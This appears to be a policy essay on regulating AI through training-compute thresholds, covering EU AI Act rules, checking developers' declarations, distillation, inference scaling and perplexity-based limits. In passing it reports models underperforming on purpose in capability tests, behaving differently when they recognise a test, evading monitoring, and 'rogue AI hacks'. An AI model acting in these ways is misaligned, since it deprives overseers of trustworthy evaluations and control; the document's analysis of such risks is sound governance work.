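The simplest change is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the current threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this would reduce the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the Commission would face a similar number about two years later.

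Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also exclude some models that a regulator would want to see, probably including most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Commission could designate such models individually, but it has postponed setting the criteria for this. It would be unwise to raise the threshold before that designation process works.

With regular reviews, the threshold would not need to last. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, what those models can do and how much more efficient training has become. At current growth rates, each new threshold would have to allow for the compute used in the largest training runs to double before the next review. Frequent changes would create uncertainty for developers, because a six-month training run could start under one threshold and finish under another. Publishing the likely range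 of future thresholds would help. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that can also act between reviews if something unexpected happens.

A relative threshold moves automatically as the largest model's training compute grows. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and on Kumar and Manning's forecast it would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could hire staff to handle. Developers would find it harder to plan, because another company's model could change whether theirs was covered. A run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have been covered when Grok 4 was the largest model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but GPT-6 Astra would have raised the threshold above it. The leading developer could also influence its competitors' duties by choosing when to disclose its compute.

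Erben and colleagues think the aim should be to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A ranking would be awkward to write directly into law, since a developer can't know its place until its competitors have reported their models. In practice, a regulator would estimate the FLOP figure that captures about the right number of models, and would again need a relative threshold or a regular review.

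Whether to raise or lower a threshold over time depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities should raise it as the largest models use more training compute. A regulator that wants to cover every model capable of a particular kind of harm would have to lower it, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Heim and Koessler note that there are also reasons to raise this second kind of threshold, for example if tests show that the models it covers are fairly harmless or if society learns to cope with them.

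Two compute thresholds could work better than one. Developers can report a FLOP figure with little effort, so the duty to notify could stay at 10^25 FLOP, while the most demanding evaluations applied only to models trained with the most compute. Kumar and Manning similarly propose lighter duties for less risky models. The Commission would still be notified about models from efficient developers such as Anthropic, and its 36 staff could concentrate on fewer models.

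### Checking what developers declare

A large training run uses enough hardware and electricity that investigators can compare the developer's declaration with chip orders, electricity bills and cloud invoices. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, which is about 33,000 chips running for 100 days with an IT load of about 49 MW.

The easiest check is to ask developers to calculate training compute both from the model's size and data and from chip time. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended requiring both, but the Commission lets developers choose one, though it can still ask for the inputs to the other. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report, which seems too lenient given how closely the methods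 usually agree. A threefold or fourfold gap would justify questions. But all these figures come from the developer, so a developer that falsified them consistently would pass the check.

Cloud companies can supply independent evidence. For billing and maintenance they already record how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. These records give an upper limit on the size of a training run, which is most useful for clearing small companies. A start-up that rented 1,000 H100s for six months could have done at most 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, even at 60% utilisation, so it can't have crossed the EU's line. (With 8-bit arithmetic it could have done twice as much, so the investigator would need to know the format.)

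The same records are much less informative about a large developer. A company with 50,000 H100s could do about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. If it declared a model at 10^26 FLOP, the rest of that capacity might have gone on experiments and serving users, as is normal, or on a training run much larger than it declared. An investigator would need detailed records of individual jobs to tell which.

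Reinforcement learning makes it harder to identify training from cloud records. Sustained heavy traffic among thousands of closely connected chips is a good sign of pre-training, but generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers. As more training takes this form, less of it will be identifiable from the records. The records also can't show whether a developer trained on its synthetic data, discarded it or published it, although the EU's count of training compute may depend on which it did.

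Access to the records is also a problem. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission clear authority to demand customer data from cloud companies. Google and some other developers run their own data centres, so their cloud records are not independent. A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it.

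Finding an undeclared training run is harder than checking a declaration. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify theirs. The revoked US order included such a rule for foreign customers. It also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. The cluster of 33,000 H100s in the example has only a third of that speed, yet it could reach the order's training-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

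A register of large clusters would show who could train a model above a compute threshold, but not who had done so, because a 10^26 FLOP run needs only about 0.2 to 0.3% of the AI compute that was running worldwide at the end of 2025. A 10^25 FLOP run needs a tenth of that. Spread over 100 days, it would draw about 5 MW, which is easy to miss among the power used by a data centre's other customers.

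If a model does much better in tests than its declared compute would suggest, regulators can also ask why. But an unusually efficient developer, as Anthropic believes itself to be, would raise the same suspicion as a dishonest one, so test scores can justify an inquiry but can't settle it. Employees know what their company trained, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for reporting false declarations. If a company trains a model on its own chips in another country, an employee's report may be the only evidence a European regulator gets.

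## What training-compute thresholds miss

Even an accurate count of training compute is useful to a regulator only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. That was a fair assumption when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and more pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their progress in other ways. Some of these use little compute, and others use compute that the legal totals leave out.

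### Unequal gains per FLOP

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in 2024 and probably built it on GPT-4o. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. The reasoning training behind these gains probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Researchers who compared the two models argued that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

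Some of that gain came from the much greater compute o1 used to answer each question, so the comparison overstates the effect of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero at least allows a comparison within one model. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Newer figures show the same pattern. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the results. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A regulator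 who ranked the models by pre-training loss alone would have looked at GPT-4.5 first.

Pre-training still matters, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.) The loss figures alone can't show how much of the recent fall came from larger training runs, which would raise a FLOP count, and how much from better methods, which would not.

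Thresholds could give each FLOP of reinforcement learning more weight than a FLOP of pre-training, but the right weight would be hard to find and would soon be out of date. It depends on how good the pre-trained model is and how well the training process rewards its answers. It would also have to fall as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. In 2025 the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and by 2026 Cursor was using several times as much compute for its own training as the base model had needed. A weight based on o1's large gain from a small amount of compute would have greatly overstated the capability of Cursor's model.

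### Compute spent on other models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible next tokens, which contain more information than the single token that follows in the text. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models this way, using a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

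The table shows the compute behind a hypothetical student model with 30 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher on the same text | 2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |
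| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 |

The student's own training is well below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the three items add up to 23 times as much. The writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind object that rules usually count only the first, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would cause a different problem. If a company distilled ten small models from one teacher, each would count as a 10^25 model, even those too weak to concern a regulator. Counting the teacher's compute again is also less necessary if the teacher is above the threshold and the regulator is already examining it. Leaving that compute out matters more when the teacher belongs to another company or is never released, because the student may then be the only model the regulator hears about.

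Synthetic data raises a similar issue. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, which is considered an extreme case. The EU would count most such work. But developers now also use models to write whole training environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2. Writing 100,000 environments of 20,000 tokens each with the 400-billion-parameter model would take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003% of its pre-training compute. Counting those operations would barely change a regulator's total, even if the environments greatly improved the next model.

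Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are similar. OpenAI researchers gave reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training a reward model can require millions of sample answers, and the EU doesn't count that compute. Running one takes fairly little compute. If it is as large as the model it scores, it uses about 2N FLOP per token, compared with 8N for generating the token and training on it, so it adds a quarter to the compute for reinforcement learning. Its effect on capability could be far greater than that.

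### Capability that depends on the user's budget

Inference scaling means getting better results from a finished model by giving it more compute at run time. A user can, for example, have the model try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens on the 400-billion-parameter model, 100 attempts take 4 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10% utilisation that is about 11 H100-hours, which would cost $17 to $34 at the rental prices used earlier.

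The calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success. A hacker can run a program to see whether it breaks into a test system, but someone with 100 designs for a new toxin can't test them so easily. Attempts are also not independent in practice, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on a given problem. Even so, a model has no single level of capability that a regulator could infer from its training compute.

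Inference scaling also offers a way around the thresholds. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could regulate inference, Ansari (2026) cites four techniques that earlier researchers identified for building a highly capable model below a threshold. Three involve training: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. The fourth is to use more run-time compute than would normally be economical, which adds nothing to the training total. Ansari suggests that enough inference might reduce the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, but presents this as a possibility rather than a measurement.

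Most companies would have little reason to make that trade. Suppose a task takes 10^16 FLOP on the larger model and ten times as much on the smaller one. The smaller model saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses 9 × 10^16 more on every task, so it uses less compute overall only for the first 1.1 billion tasks. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly. A criminal group or an intelligence agency might need only a few thousand tasks, in which case the smaller model would use much less compute overall.

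In his 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argues that the consequences depend on where companies use the extra inference. If they use it mainly at deployment, he expects it to derail governance by training-compute thresholds. Open models and the theft of closed ones would also matter less, because a copy of the parameters is of limited use without the chips to run it well. The first models to match human experts would have less impact too, since they would be expensive to run. If companies instead use the extra inference during training, the effects are less clear. They range from renewed growth in pre-training to a form of self-improvement in which a model reasons at length and its successor learns to reach the same answers quickly.

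On the first of these paths, the larger the scale of use, the fewer people a regulator has to worry about. Suppose expert-level work costs $1,000 of compute per task. Anyone who downloads the model could afford a few tasks, but 10,000 a day would cost $10 million, which only governments and large companies could pay. Inference scaling would therefore limit large-scale use of AI to a few actors, but many people could still afford small, one-off misuse.

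Since Ord wrote, inference compute has grown both during training and at run time. The EU's rules cover the growth during training better, because the Commission counts compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating most synthetic data towards the threshold, but never compute used to run models for users.

Tools can also improve a model's performance without more training. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers cite Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's models to software tools and databases and makes them much better at programming. They also show that o3 performs far better with tools than without. A company that adds tools to someone else's model can therefore change the model's capabilities without getting closer to the EU's threshold for modified models, which is based on training compute.

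### Is a rough filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As Ansari summarises it, the relationship between training compute and risk shifts over time because a given amount of compute produces more capability each year, and a model trained with more compute is sometimes less risky than one trained with less. Capability also depends partly on how people use a model. Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail to reduce risk.

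Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler claimed only that compute is a sensible first filter, not that it measures risk. Despite the problems they list, the researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind say that thresholds could serve to identify models that deserve scrutiny rather than to predict their exact capabilities. They also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the companies that spend the most on compute.

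A compute threshold can work as a filter even if compute and risk are only loosely linked. Suppose 77 models are above the threshold, and nine of the world's ten models with some dangerous capability are among them. A regulator who tests all 77 will find those nine. It matters little that the other 68 turn out to be safe, or that the most dangerous model ranks fortieth by compute. The filter's real failure is missing the tenth model, which may be the only one whose developer takes no precautions.

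The two sides therefore disagree about how often dangerous models fall below the threshold, which regulators could measure. Hooker's case would be strong if tests kept finding such models there, but if tests almost never did, the filter would be good enough. To find out, regulators would have to test a random sample of models from below the threshold as well as those above it. If none of 20 sampled models had the dangerous capability, regulators could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the models below the threshold had it. If none of 100 did, that limit would fall to 3%.

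Very capable models can fall below the common threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. A forum discussion started by backslashN calls this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a secret project might need fewer chips than the agreements' designers assumed.

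In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replied that a threshold's usefulness depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That supports using a threshold for now, but not keeping it at 10^26. After another threefold gain, training an equally capable model would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which 33,000 H100s could do in about a month.

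Regularly lowering the threshold would account for efficiency gains but not for distillation, reward models or run-time compute, which change what a FLOP count leaves out. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind make this distinction and doubt that simple updates will be enough.

A law can identify the right developer and still not apply to what goes wrong. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported in September that the state's SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the veto a mistake. A better compute threshold would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI already trains some of the world's largest models.

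### What regulators could measure instead

| Measure | What it measures | When it is available | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources used to train one model | Before training | Rely on distillation or run-time compute |
| Capability tests | What a model can do with a given budget and set of tools | Once a version of the model exists | Make the model do badly on purpose, or test it with too small a budget |
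| Number of users | How many people a model could affect | After release | Sell through other companies and count each as one customer |
| Total R&D spending | Resources used for all of a developer's models | Each quarter or year | Record research as a cost of serving customers |
| Duties on inference providers | How customers use models | While the models run | Spread the work over many accounts, or run an open model privately |
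| Combined measures | Several of the above | When the last part is available | Offset a high figure on one part with a low one on another |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, but a result applies only to the budget and tools that the testers used. In the example above, a tester who allowed one attempt would see a 1% success rate, while a user with $34 could get 63%. Testers should report results at several budgets and estimate what users with larger budgets could achieve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects to happen more often as they improve. Capability tests also can't easily replace an initial filter, because someone still has to decide which of the world's many models to test.

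The number of users is a better measure than training compute of how much damage an ordinary fault could do. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider this number when it designates a model individually, and presumes a high impact if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users is a poor measure of misuse, since one capable user may be enough. It also misses models that a company keeps for its own research.

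A threshold based on R&D spending would apply to the developer instead of the model. It would cover the experiments, teacher models, reward models and failed runs that a FLOP count leaves out, and no one would have to decide which model each contributed to. On the figures given earlier, a threshold of $1 billion a year in R&D compute would have covered OpenAI in 2024, but not MiniMax or Z.ai. A covered company would have obligations for all its models, including internal ones, so it would gain nothing by moving compute from pre-training to distillation.

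Spending thresholds also have weaknesses. The same chips can serve customers and run experiments at different times of day, so a company has some freedom in how it records their cost. A company like Cursor, which starts from another developer's open model, may spend little and still have a strong product. A spending threshold also does not show which of a large developer's models to examine first.

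Regulators could also ask developers for information about how they work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. These measures could give warning of a rapid advance before any new model exists, but they depend heavily on the evaluators' independence.

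Duties on inference providers are the most direct response to run-time compute. A cloud company that runs models could have to identify large customers, keep records and stop certain uses. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that providers already used the underlying technology for 15 of them. They work only if the provider cooperates and the user has limited skill, and none was adequate against a provider backed by a capable state. (These are mostly one researcher's ratings. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed on five.)

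This is also harder than checking a training run because it involves much less compute. A provider can easily notice a customer who wants 33,000 chips for 100 days, but 100 attempts at a dangerous task took only 11 H100-hours in the example. To find those attempts, the provider would have to look at what customers ask the model to do, which intrudes on their privacy far more than counting chips. Nobody would be monitoring a user who ran an open model on private hardware.

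Hooker and others have suggested combining several measures, but the effect depends on how a law combines them. With a weighted average, a company can offset a high score on one measure with a low score on another, and someone has to justify the weights. A rule that applies when a model exceeds any one of several limits is harder to avoid, though it covers more models. California instead applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have both trained a model above 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year. This protects small companies, but it also exempts a small company with a very capable model.

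### Limiting models by how well they predict text

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure other than training compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

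For a text of T tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Log-perplexity = −(sum of ln p over all tokens) ÷ T

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the pre-training loss. A log-perplexity of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.70, or about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

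Pachocki expects major new capabilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has recently been falling by 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 before. At the newer rate, models would cross the range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, rather than the eleven months it would have taken at the older rate. The steps between limits would therefore have to be large, or the milestones quick to reach.

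Perplexity reflects improvements in method and data that a FLOP count omits. If a developer doubles its training efficiency between two 10^26 FLOP runs, the second will use the same compute as the first but reach a lower perplexity. A perplexity threshold therefore continues to mark the same level of pre-training as the compute needed to reach it falls. Perplexity would also reflect at least part of the gain from distillation during pre-training, if distillation made the student model better at predicting text. Developers can measure perplexity during training, which is later than they can estimate compute but earlier than they can test the finished model.

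Comparing companies is harder, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The companies would also need to use the same text, which none of their models could have trained on.

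Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could change their training in ways that made the loss worse without weakening the model, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Third, a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

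OpenAI's own models strongly support the first objection, and Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pre-training. On the second, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective or data for reasons that might be genuine. Auditors could train the model further to see whether its prediction improved suspiciously fast.

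Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If efficiency improved 2.8-fold in a year, as one of the earlier estimates suggests, a company that broke the agreement after a year could apply the whole improvement in a single training run. They still think the limit would be worthwhile because it would delay the most capable models, but they prefer other ways of slowing development and would also restrict research on pre-training methods.

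Kaplan would measure three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score covers what reinforcement learning adds, which neither loss nor a simple FLOP count measures well. But the score is available later, and like any other test result, it depends on the run-time budget.

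Much of the disagreement is about using perplexity to stop development. A company that would have to halt its most valuable project has a strong reason to manipulate the measurement, and stopping the wrong model would be a serious mistake. Both problems are less serious if crossing the limit only triggers a review of the model. A regulator could require notification when a planned run exceeds a compute threshold, when the loss falls below an agreed level, or when a finished model passes a capability score. If the loss level were set just below GPT-4o's and the capability score at 145, GPT-4.5 would have met the loss test and o3 the capability test.
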